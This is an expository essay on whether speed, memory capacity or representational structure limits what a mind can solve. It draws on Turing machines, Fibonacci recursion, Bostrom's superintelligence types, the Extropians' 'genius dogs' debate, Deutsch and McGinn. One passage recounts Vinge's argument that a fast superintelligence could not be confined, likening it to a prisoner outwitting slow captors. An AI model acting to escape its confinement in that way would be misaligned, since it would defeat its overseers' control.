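# Capacity and speed as limits on general intelligence

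## What capacity and speed mean, and when one of them is the limit

A person, an animal or a computer program solves problems by taking in information, keeping some of it and working on it step by step. Such a system can improve by running faster, which is speed, or by holding and handling more at once, which is capacity. Psychologists who study intelligence, computer scientists who study what machines can compute, and AI forecasters have all had to ask whether speed or capacity limits what a system can find out, and how much a gain in one can make up for a lack of the other.

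If two clerks have the same memory but one works ten times as fast, the slow clerk can work out in ten days whatever the fast one works out in a day, provided the job can wait. Two other clerks work at the same speed, but one can hold four digits in mind and the other can hold forty. If someone reads out two six-digit numbers and asks for their product, the clerk who can hold only four digits will lose part of the question before starting unless they can write it down, and an extra hour won't bring it back.

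The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass the human one, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, but is not necessarily faster at other tasks. Bostrom holds that any of them could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. How plausible that is depends a good deal on what a system can do with more speed but the same memory.

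### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How many elementary steps a system carries out per second | How fast a cashier scans items |
| Serial steps | Steps that must come one after another, because each needs the result of the one before | A treasure hunt in which each clue gives the place of the next |
| Working store | The information a system can keep active and change while solving a problem (working memory in people) | The running total while adding up a bill in one's head |
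| Long-term store | The information a system retains between problems, such as learned facts or a neural network's trained weights | The multiplication table learnt at school |
| Parallel width | How many operations a system performs at the same moment | The number of open checkouts |
| Representational structure | The forms in which a system can encode things, which fix the hypotheses it can consider at all | A street map without heights, on which nobody can look for the flattest route |
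| External memory | Storage outside the system that it can read and write | A shopping list |

*Capacity* covers the working store, the long-term store and parallel width. A system can have more of one without more of the others, so it usually matters which one a claim is about.

Speed and parallel width both raise the amount of work a system can do in an hour, but only speed raises the number of serial steps it can do in that time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as a single hard puzzle, but extra processors reduce the solving time only for the stack.

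"Capacity" can be confusing because it also has a meaning in information theory, the mathematical study of communication, where a channel's capacity is a rate measured in bits per second. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. Zheng and Meister use such rates for people in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). In the game of twenty questions, for example, a guesser who wins routinely shows that the other player can choose among about 2^20, or a million, things in the few seconds allowed, which is a rate of 10 bits per second or less. The review *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* compares that rate with an upper bound on what the brain could store, about 10^14 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) at roughly 5 bits each. Filling a store of that size at 10 bits per second would take about 1.6 million years. Running the same brain twice as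 fast would double its rate without changing how much it could store.

So an author who credits some ability to greater "capacity" may be including speed. Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, trace human uniqueness to growth in a global capacity to process information and share it among systems such as memory and attention. That capacity could grow through faster processing as well as through a larger store, and the thesis in that form is compatible with either. According to *Limitless capacity*, a paper on short-term memory, some psychologists use "capacity" to mean a fixed number of slots, others a limited resource that a person divides among items, and others a limit on how long certain information lasts.

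### Binding constraints and reach

A resource is a *binding constraint* if having more of it, with the others held fixed, would change which problems the system solves. If a student runs out of time before the last exam question, but could have answered it with another half hour or by working faster, then time and speed are both binding. A student who never learnt the formula gains nothing from the half hour, but would have been helped by an evening with the textbook (long-term store) or a formula sheet on the desk (external memory). More than one resource can be binding at once. Sometimes no single resource is binding, as when a student lacks both the formula and the time to use it.

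Speed or time was the limit if the system would have succeeded by running faster or longer, with everything else fixed. If it would still have failed, the limit was some part of capacity or something else, and this test can't identify which.

Running faster can help where running longer does not. If the items in a working store fade after twenty seconds, a faster system can fit more steps into that time. Speed can then make up for some of the missing capacity. The *exchange rate* between two resources is how much more of one is needed to keep performance the same after a given loss of the other.

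The *reach* of a system is the set of problems it can solve. Its reach in principle is what it could solve with unlimited time and no other changes. Its reach in practice is what it can solve within a stated time limit, such as an hour or a human lifetime. If a system's memory does not fade, more speed can greatly extend its reach in practice but not its reach in principle, because the slower version would eventually solve the same problems.

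### Keeping results to save time

The Fibonacci numbers begin with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it: 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Counting from 0 as number zero, the 30th is 832,040. A program can find it by following the definition literally. It calls itself to get the 29th and 28th numbers and adds them, gets the 29th by calling itself for the 28th and 27th, and continues down to the two starting values. Programmers call this plain recursion. Because the program doesn't save its results for reuse, it computes the 28th number twice, the 27th three times and the 26th five times, and these counts keep growing as Fibonacci numbers.

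The total follows from a fact in the programming textbook at Source Academy: the calls form a branching tree, and the number of end points in the tree for the *n*th Fibonacci number is Fib(*n*+1). For *n* = 30 that is 1,346,269. A tree that splits in two at every fork has one fork fewer than it has ends, so the number of calls is

2 × Fib(31) − 1 = 2 × 1,346,269 − 1 = 2,692,537.

The web page *Fibonacci and Leonardo Numbers* lists the same figure in its table of call counts. Someone with a pencil would instead start from 0 and 1, keep the last two numbers, and add them to get the next. Reaching the 30th number this way takes 29 additions.

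Plain recursion performs one addition at each fork, 1,346,268 in all, or about 46,000 times as many as the pencil method. Counting additions only, a machine that discards its results would have to be 46,000 times as fast to finish at the same time. For the 40th number it would have to be 4.2 million times as fast. For the 100th, the pencil method needs 99 additions and plain recursion needs about 5.7 × 10^20, which would take some 18,000 years at a billion a second. No fixed speed advantage is enough for every *n*, because the ratio keeps growing. Plain recursion does eventually get the right answer, so in principle both methods can compute the same numbers.

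The quick method doesn't need a bigger store than the slow one. Composing Programs' *2.8 Efficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook, measures both resources for the 19th number. Plain recursion made 13,529 calls but never had more than 19 of them pending at once. A version that looks up every result it has already found made 20 calls. For the 30th number, plain recursion would keep up to 30 calls pending, which is more than the pencil method has to remember. The time saving comes partly from what the program keeps and partly from someone having noticed that two results are enough. The Source Academy textbook similarly notes that the quick version depended on noticing a way to recast the computation. I would count that part of the gain under representational structure, and extra memory doesn't supply it automatically.

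### Turing machines and the unlimited tape

The standard account of what can be computed in principle comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which compares a person calculating on paper to a simple machine. The machine has a finite number of inner states and a tape ("the analogue of paper") divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. A fixed table of rules determines everything the machine does. For each combination of inner state and scanned symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, which way to move one square, and the next state.

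A Turing machine can do useful work with a very small table of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes one with four working states that adds two numbers. It writes a number *n* as *n*+1 strokes, so 3 + 4 starts as four strokes, a gap and five strokes. The machine erases the leftmost stroke, moves right to the gap and fills it, then returns to the left end and erases one more. Eight strokes remain, which stand for 7. The same four states can add numbers with a million strokes each, because the tape holds the numbers and the states only record which stage the machine has reached.

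Turing then showed that one machine can do the work of all the others. This universal machine has another machine's rule table written on its tape as ordinary symbols. Further along the tape, it records the other machine's inner state, tape contents and position at each step. The universal machine reads the latest entry in this record, finds the rule that applies, writes the next entry, and repeats. It does this only by finding, comparing and copying strings of symbols. With a small fixed set of rules and enough tape, it can run any program.

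This result depends on the tape, which has to hold the program, the data and all the intermediate work, and which has no limit on its length by definition. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, points out that in 1936 Turing did not think of the tape as the machine's memory, although textbooks now do. Turing justified the finite number of inner states by the limits of human memory, and the tape stood for a notebook outside the head. In the terms used here, a universal machine is a system with a small, fixed working store and unlimited external memory.

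A machine without unlimited tape is not universal. If it has *b* bits of storage, including its inner states, and receives nothing from outside, it can be in at most 2^*b* conditions. Its rules fix what follows each condition, so once it returns to an earlier one it repeats the same loop forever, and more time yields nothing new. This limit is usually far off. A machine with only 100 bits, running at a billion steps a second, could go forty trillion years before it had to repeat a condition. Real systems tend to run out of storage well before that. For example, 16 bits cannot hold the number 832,040, which takes 20 bits, however long the machine runs. However, a theorem Ryan Williams proved in 2025 shows that many long computations need less tape than one would guess.

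"Computable in principle" therefore means computable without limits on memory or time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite memory and potentially infinite time, and adds that some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Anyone who argues that a mind could solve a problem in principle because it can imitate a Turing machine is assuming that the mind has unlimited memory as well as unlimited time.

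Recent theorems about language models concern the same resource. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can run any program without growing in size if its context window is long enough. The context window is the stretch of text the model can draw on when it produces the next word. With a window of length *s*, a transformer can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with about *s* squares of tape. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single fixed transformer of finite precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length. The two results seem to conflict, but they rest on different assumptions. Li and Wang adjust the model's encoding of word positions as the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues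 hold it fixed, so rounding makes distant positions indistinguishable. When Qiao and colleagues add a memory module and simple tools, the combined system can imitate any Turing machine.

A system that can run any program may also still lack the right one. Li and Wang note that their transformer could run Levin's universal search, a procedure that tries all possible programs and solves any search problem as fast as the best of them, up to a constant factor. That factor roughly doubles with each additional bit in the length of the program sought. Even for a program of modest length, the guarantee therefore shows what the transformer could solve in principle but has little practical use.

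### When a fast system can imitate a wide one

Speed and parallel width both add work per hour, so a fast enough system can replace a wide one by doing the work in turn, provided it can store the intermediate results. One example in Liu and colleagues is a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its neighbours. With 1,000 cells and 1,000 processors, the whole row changes in one step. One processor that runs 1,000 times as fast can update the cells in turn and finish at the same time, but it has to store the row and keep each old value until the neighbouring cells have used it. If it has room for only ten cells and nowhere else to write, it can't store the row, however fast it runs.

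Half of Li and Wang's proof works this way. A transformer processes all the words in its window together, while a Turing machine handles one square at a time. To imitate the transformer, the Turing machine keeps the whole window in a buffer on its tape, uses a similar amount of extra tape as working space, and deletes the oldest word after each new one.

Width is a much poorer substitute for speed. Another thousand processors won't produce the automaton's next row any sooner, because it can't be computed until the current row is finished. Some simple rules allow a machine to skip ahead without computing every row in between, but for others computer scientists believe, though they haven't proved, that no parallel machine of reasonable size can do this.

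*Superintelligence 5* suggests on similar grounds that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. It includes one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge, and its response is that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times. That seems right only if the system can store what all the members know. A mind that runs ten times as fast as a specialist, but has only one specialist's long-term memory capacity and no library, does not replace ten specialists in different fields.

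## The dog's mind run at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a dog to suggest that speed alone might do little for a mind. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and argued that nobody could keep it confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of thinking.

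Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at higher speed "weak superhumanity." "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say exactly what. To convey the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take just under nine hours. He clearly expected the answer to be no, but he gave no argument.

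He applied the same distinction to people in a 1998 post included in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. If engineers copied human minds into computers and increased the clock rate, outsiders would see a form of superhumanity. But the copies "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint".

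In his 1993 essay, Vinge also considers the opposite case, a human-equivalent mind that runs slowly on weaker hardware. He thought this far-fetched because he expected that developing the software would take a lot of experimentation, and therefore hardware more powerful than the human brain. Still, a computer that has enough memory but is a thousand times too slow could run a human mind at a thousandth of the normal rate. A computer with a thousandth of the necessary memory could not run the mind unless it kept most of it in external memory and fetched parts as needed. If the slow human would eventually have human insights and the fast dog never would, they differ in something other than speed.

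Vinge also wrote in the essay that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. This is harder to defend, because a brain has far too many possible states to be forced into a loop that soon, and if it can store as much as the upper bound given earlier, it wouldn't run out of room either. Vinge may have meant a limit on the kinds of thought a fixed mind can form, which the dog example also depends on.

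### Bostrom's twenty poodles

In October 1997 Nick Bostrom put a similar question to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Would a human brain be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and would a dog's? For the human, Bostrom (1997) relied in *Genius dogs* on universality, the ability to carry out the steps of any Turing machine, which a person can do by hand with enough scrap paper, time and patience. A sped-up person could therefore run whatever program a superintelligence runs, and Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise.

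He thought even dogs could do it if someone wrote the program down for them. In his deliberately silly recipe, trainers spend a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. They then upload the dogs' brains to an enormous computer, which presents the symbols on a virtual tape to each simulated optic nerve and reads the answer from the motor nerves. The instructions are on the tape too, so the dogs don't have to remember them. Bored dogs will make mistakes, but not all at the same moment, so the majority answer counts as the output. Any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program is either a universal intelligence algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

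*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives estimates of the human brain's computing power of between 10^15 and 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Suppose the dogs complete one such operation per second, which is generous, since a Turing machine needs many steps for a single multiplication. They would then take at least 32 million years to reproduce one second of the genius's thought. A million-fold speed-up would reduce this to 32 years. The voting would also need more than twenty dogs. If each poodle errs independently one time in twenty, ten or more of the twenty will be wrong about once in 90 million steps, or more than ten million times in that one second of thought.

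So the recipe could work in principle, but it gives the dogs much more than speed. They get a tape as external memory, a program written by someone else, and a reason to keep going. Each dog has to keep little more than the current symbol and instruction in working memory.

The cryptographer Hal Finney replied within an hour, under the title *Re: Genius dogs*. Finney (1997) objected that Bostrom had assumed the existence of a superintelligent program, when the interesting question was how hard it would be to create one. He also argued that the dogs would not be the superintelligence, and compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle's opponents reply that any understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the man. Finney wanted to know instead whether a person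 who thought a million times as fast would be superintelligent through "native reasoning powers" alone.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997) made the same point about the program more bluntly. In his view, it makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer performs the operations, because only the program can be intelligent or unintelligent. His answer to the original question was no if intelligence means "smartness", and yes if it means operations per second.

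Anders Sandberg, who trained in computational neuroscience, drew a related distinction between qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, and quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time (Sandberg 1997). He held that speeding up a mind increases only the second, and that an uploaded dog will remain a dog even if it lives for millennia. The distinction is less clear for a single very long problem, such as a proof that would take a mathematician 500 years, because speed can make such a problem solvable in practice. Sandberg's claim about the dog concerns what it could do in principle, since it implies that the dog would never reach a human insight, however many years it had.

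### A short program and a very fast computer

Bostrom conceded that only the whole system would be superintelligent, but defended the idea that the program might be simple. Bostrom (1997) imagined a person of normal intelligence who knows some programming and has an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He hypothesized that someone could teach this person within a week to program the computer to become superintelligent. One method would be to simulate evolution from the conditions on Earth four billion years ago. Bostrom thought a suitable algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might find one in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had done so because the algorithm would be too inefficient to be useful.

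Bostrom answered yes to Finney's question about the million-fold faster person, provided that the person had enough motivation, could cope with the sensory problems, and had learnt a universal intelligence algorithm from someone. On this view, speed can replace a great deal of cleverness, but the person still needs to be told the algorithm, whereas Finney had asked whether the person could find it.

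Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan (1997), thought the algorithm was already known. He described it as trying many things, keeping whatever works best and repeating, and said the hard part was how to represent ideas and select among them. Bostrom (1997) agreed that selection was a problem. The person with the fast computer couldn't judge every candidate program by hand, so the computer would need a formal test of intelligence. A fixed IQ test such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles, would not work, because the search would produce a network that answered those particular questions and failed on others, and more speed would only produce that network sooner.

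The discussion then turned to an infinitely fast computer. Finney (1997) quotes Bostrom as doubting that such a machine was logically consistent, because it could determine within a second whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for all programs. A finite increase in speed, however large, does not give a computer this ability. Finney saw the imagined machine as a way to set aside how much computation is needed and ask how hard it would be to think of a method for creating intelligence.

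### Speeding up the mind, its surroundings or both

Hutter (2012) considers what happens to an agent's surroundings when its thinking speeds up. If both speed up by the same factor, the change is visible only by an outside clock. A simulated dog in a simulated park, both running a million times as fast, lives an ordinary dog's life. Vinge's thousand years of "doggy living" seems to describe this case, so his question is about a dog that lives for a thousand years, and its speed doesn't matter.

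In the ordinary world, a dog that normally picks up a new scent every second would, if its mind ran a million times faster, wait eleven and a half days of its own time for each one. Hutter argues that such an agent can think more about each observation, which should lead to better decisions, but that it becomes short of information. He suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he considers this much less clear than the limit on how much information a slow agent can use. Sandberg (2018) similarly warns that fast decisions may not be better, because they may rest on little data. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the agent more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

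Waiting for information limits some subjects more than others. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggests that doubling the speed of all astronomers would achieve little because they would still have to wait for telescope time, whereas thinking speed is the main limit in mathematics. It adds that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that in most fields researchers limit progress more than instruments do. A fast human could therefore make a good deal of progress between observations, but whether a fast dog could depends on what it does while it waits.

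Hutter also points out that more computation helps only if the algorithm makes good use of it. A program that already plays perfect noughts and crosses can't improve by running faster. Many chess programs play better with more time. On realistic learning problems, many algorithms improve for a while and then level off below the best possible result. In these terms, the claim that the dog remains a dog means that its way of learning levels off.

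This claim about dogs doesn't hold for every possible mind. Hutter's counterexample is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decisions in any environment if it had infinite computation. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Hutter notes that programs can get closer and closer to it. A slow approximation could gain a lot from running faster. Hutter also writes that humans are more intelligent than dogs but not faster, and admits that nobody can pinpoint exactly why.

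### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's 2014 book describes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Speed superintelligence corresponds to Vinge's weak superhumanity. A mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed are about four and a half years. Collective superintelligence does best on work that people can divide up and check separately, such as designing the parts of a spacecraft. Quality superintelligence is the closest to strong superhumanity. Bostrom illustrates it by comparing humans with other animals, and most people with those who have a specific deficit, such as people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise simple tunes but are normal in most other respects. This suggests that some abilities need specialised circuits as well as general processing power.

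The three forms have the same indirect reach, but *Superintelligence 5* notes that they differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each can carry out itself. Bostrom doubts that anyone can rank them strictly by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast or clever each is. Speed is best for long chains of steps. Quality seems to him the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are practically beyond the other two.

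Equal indirect reach does not extend to a fast dog. A fast human could study computer science and neuroscience and eventually build something cleverer, but a fast dog could not do so unless a trainer provided a program. Bostrom attributes the same indirect reach to present-day humanity only by assuming that people will eventually create some form of superintelligence. Equal indirect reach therefore depends on the ability to do the necessary research, and speed only determines how long that research takes.

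### What the dog might lack

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper explains this limit in terms of representational structure. He writes that some people probably can't understand linear algebra, though they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape if they were immortal and never bored. Running the simulation wouldn't make them understand it, because their own brains would contain no representations suited to linear algebra. He says that an immortal mouse could in principle run such a simulation too. He also believes that chimpanzees cannot represent a number like thirty-seven. If he is right, extra time would not help the dog, because it could never consider the relevant hypothesis.

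But several other explanations predict the same thousand years without a human insight:

| What the dog may lack | Why a thousand years might not help | What one could change to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Working store | If an idea requires five things in mind at once and the dog can hold three, every attempt fails | Enlarge the working store and nothing else |
| Representational structure | The dog never considers a hypothesis that it can't encode | Give it a new form of encoding, such as one for exact numbers |
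| Language | It can't learn from what others have found, or put its own findings into words | Give it a language and someone to talk to |
| The goal of inquiry | It spends the time on food, play and sleep | Make it want explanations as much as food |

Vinge's question changes only the amount of time, so it can't distinguish between the four. The experiments in the last column might not distinguish between them either. If the dog lacks both language and curiosity, adding only one could have no effect, and each would wrongly appear not to matter. The four are also connected. Number words provide a new way to represent quantities, and good notation reduces how much a mind has to keep active, so a dog with language might also improve in the first two rows.

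The dog's lack of language may not explain its limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* cautions that animals without language may have many capacities that people often assume require it. Recent claims it lists include episodic memory, the memory of particular events, in dogs. The goal of inquiry deserves more attention than it gets. Bostrom added electric shocks to his recipe and "sufficient motivation" to his answer to Finney, which suggests that he didn't expect speed to produce persistence. The answer to Vinge's question seems obvious, perhaps partly because people picture the dog spending a very long time doing what dogs normally do.

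The comparison is also unfair to the dog. Human insights such as the theory of relativity came from people who had inherited language, writing and centuries of mathematics. A fairer comparison is a human who grew up without language or company and then lived for a thousand years. It's far from obvious that this person would discover relativity, or even algebra. Yudkowsky considers a version of this objection, that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to their numbers and communication. One of his replies is that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. That is plausible, but it is another intuition about a case nobody has observed.

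Intuitions about people vary more. Finney believed that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. Sullivan agreed that a dog's hardware prevents it from making such discoveries, but thought that a normal person, or one not far above average, might make them. He blamed poor education for much of the apparent difference between people, and noted that he had learnt calculus in eighth grade only because his parents had fought for him to take algebra in fifth. In the terms used here, he thought most people lack something that teaching can add to the long-term store.

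Finney had suggested testing his view by giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society. Comparing timed and untimed tests can show whether extra time changes scores on such puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about relativity. A person who eventually solved every puzzle would have shown that time was the limit on the puzzles, but relativity also required concepts that nobody had yet formed. A person who failed might have lacked some part of capacity or might have given up.

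## A human with pencil, paper and unlimited time

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks dogs lack the right program, not speed. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a dog caught in a bush that can only shake itself, because it has no concept of making things worse for a moment to get out. Deutsch thinks people have the right program and, with enough time and memory, can understand anything that has an explanation.

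He argues for this in chapter 3 of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond the capacity of human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the passage. Combined with the interview, it gives this argument:

1. The human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it can run any program.
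2. The only limits that its hardware places on thought are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. They have used pencil and paper for centuries and now use computers. If another being thinks faster because of better technology, people can adopt the technology.
4. Some kinds of thought, such as mathematical insight, may depend on a special part of the brain. But that part exchanges signals with the rest of the brain like any other, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job.
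5. If people with all these aids still could not understand something, it would have no explanation at all. To claim that such things exist is like appealing to the supernatural.
6. People can therefore understand anything that has an explanation.

Deutsch's claim is about what a person can do in principle, and he accepts that some computations are too long for anyone to finish. His example is the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which can take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

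"Memory" in the third step covers both external memory and the working store. Paper adds only external memory, while the brain add-ons that Deutsch discusses in the interview could also enlarge the working store. If understanding some theory required a larger working store, the add-ons might help where paper would not, but the argument would then be about a person with an altered brain.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which is not a claim about computation. A universal computer can find explanations only if it has a program that does so. Deutsch distinguishes between being able to run any program and being a "universal explainer". In chapter 7 he guesses that humans acquired the second ability in a single jump, admits that there is little explanation of it, and calls his assumption tentative.

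Deutsch defends the fifth step mainly by arguing against the alternative. He told Patel that "this problem is insoluble" is a bad explanation unless it comes with a reason. Without one, somebody could just as well assert that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians do have such a reason when they prove that a proposition is undecidable. Even if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he adds, physicists could write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties. Rejecting unexplained limits is a sensible rule for choosing between theories, but a limit can exist even if nobody can explain it, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees although no chimpanzee can explain why.

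### Patel's objections and the ape's brain

Patel doubted that people can expand their memory and speed as easily as Deutsch suggests. He cited a literacy survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people cannot, for example, total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a group this large cannot all have defective hardware, so the cause must be software, which for him includes what people have learnt, how their culture thinks and what they want. He mentioned that Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, but that some of Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate and quickly learnt languages they had never wanted to speak.

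Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take lower-paid jobs. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, which might depend on the child's appearance. This reply is weak because it relies on a factor researchers have not found. His better reply is that software can be genetic too, and can still change after birth. The twin correlation is evidence about why people's scores differ, but it doesn't show that low scorers would fail with unlimited time and good teaching.

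However, Deutsch's position is very hard to test. If someone fails to learn quantum computing after years of trying, Deutsch can always say that they didn't want it enough, or that their existing ideas had not prepared them for it.

Deutsch also thinks that an ape's brain could run a human mind. Transferring the program would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, which he considers highly immoral because it would create a person in deficient hardware. An ape has far less memory than a human, but he guesses that it has enough, since people never use all of theirs at once. While he talks to Patel, he isn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano. But that knowledge is in his long-term memory, so the example doesn't show that an ape's working memory could hold what he is using in the conversation. The changes would also give the ape a new representational structure, whereas Bostrom's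 poodles kept their own brains and read the program from a tape. So even if the transfer worked, it would not show what an ordinary ape could do with more time.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argues that some theories are out of reach for reasons unrelated to speed or memory. A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume believed human ideas to be. It could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature, and wonder why. But however long it had, it could never form the idea of a molecule, because it cannot perceive one.

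McGinn believes that people are in a similar position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it. Introspection reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial arrangement could make the connection intelligible. He thinks inference doesn't help either, because scientists who explain physical observations introduce only the concepts those observations require, and consciousness is not among the observations.

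In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Jerry Fodor writes that, on McGinn's view, people are either not smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or "smart in the wrong way", which may amount to the same thing. But the two call for different remedies. A mind that isn't smart enough might succeed with more time or a larger working store. McGinn writes that the difficulty is "not the size of the problem but its type", and that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He suspects that the missing theory is fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution.

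McGinn's account of how people form concepts seems too narrow. He says that they form the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of ordinary objects, but nobody formed the concept of a quantum state that way. He also concedes that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and that a mind which formed all its concepts without either might be able to solve the mind-body problem. People already form some concepts this way, so McGinn needs to explain why they couldn't form concepts about the brain this way too.

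The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which people can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism of biology. The same genes that enable people to grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings, and he expects genes to limit minds in the same way. A simple problem for one species may be a mystery for another. For example, no amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because rats lack the concept.

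Chomsky also responds directly to Deutsch, arguing that the search for better explanations may be infinite but still have limits. For example, English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. Similarly, there are infinitely many integers, but they don't include all the real numbers.

Neither example helps him much. There are too many real numbers for each to have its own finite description, but that limits any mind that uses finite descriptions, not just human ones. English contains no Greek sentences, but an English speaker can state the same facts. Vlerick (2014) develops this second point in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. One creature might specify a location by two coordinates, and another by dividing a map into frames and each frame into smaller frames. Neither can use the other's method, but both can pick out the same point as precisely as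 they like. Human minds may therefore lack many possible representations without being cut off from any part of the world.

This shows that a limited set of representations *need not* leave anything out, but Vlerick accepts that the human set might leave something out. McGinn's imaginary mind has no second way to represent molecules.

### Having a theory without grasping it

People can sometimes write down and use a correct theory without finding it intelligible. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn overlooks this possibility. His evidence is that the link between brain and mind seems bewildering. What he concludes is that people can never have the true theory of it. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish four situations:

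| Can people have the true theory? | Do they grasp a theory intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Earth moves round the Sun |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition, possibly |
| No | Yes, but a false one | Philosophers who believe they have explained consciousness, according to McGinn |
| No | No | The rest of us on consciousness, according to McGinn |

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, call the first column *representational access* and the second *imaginative* understanding. They illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but a person can still count its corners and edges on paper. Each corner has four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges.

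In his lecture, Chomsky gives the example of Newton, who thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, even though his theory of gravity required it. According to Chomsky, scientists gradually stopped asking for a world they could conceive and settled for intelligible theories about it. He and his critics seem to agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether it was a defeat. The Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* is similarly ambiguous about what understanding means. It sides with Rees because most physicists can't grasp quantum mechanics either, but that counts against Deutsch only if understanding has to be intuitive.

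Boudry and colleagues also argue that McGinn and Chomsky should judge the brain together with its tools, rather than unaided. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and predicting that humans would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people now understand curved space-time with the help of mathematics, instruments and cooperation. Vlerick adds that tools can change how people reason as well as how much they can process. Kant thought that people could only conceive of space and time as absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. Because people can combine tools in new ways, Boudry and colleagues expect scientific progress to slow down rather than stop abruptly.

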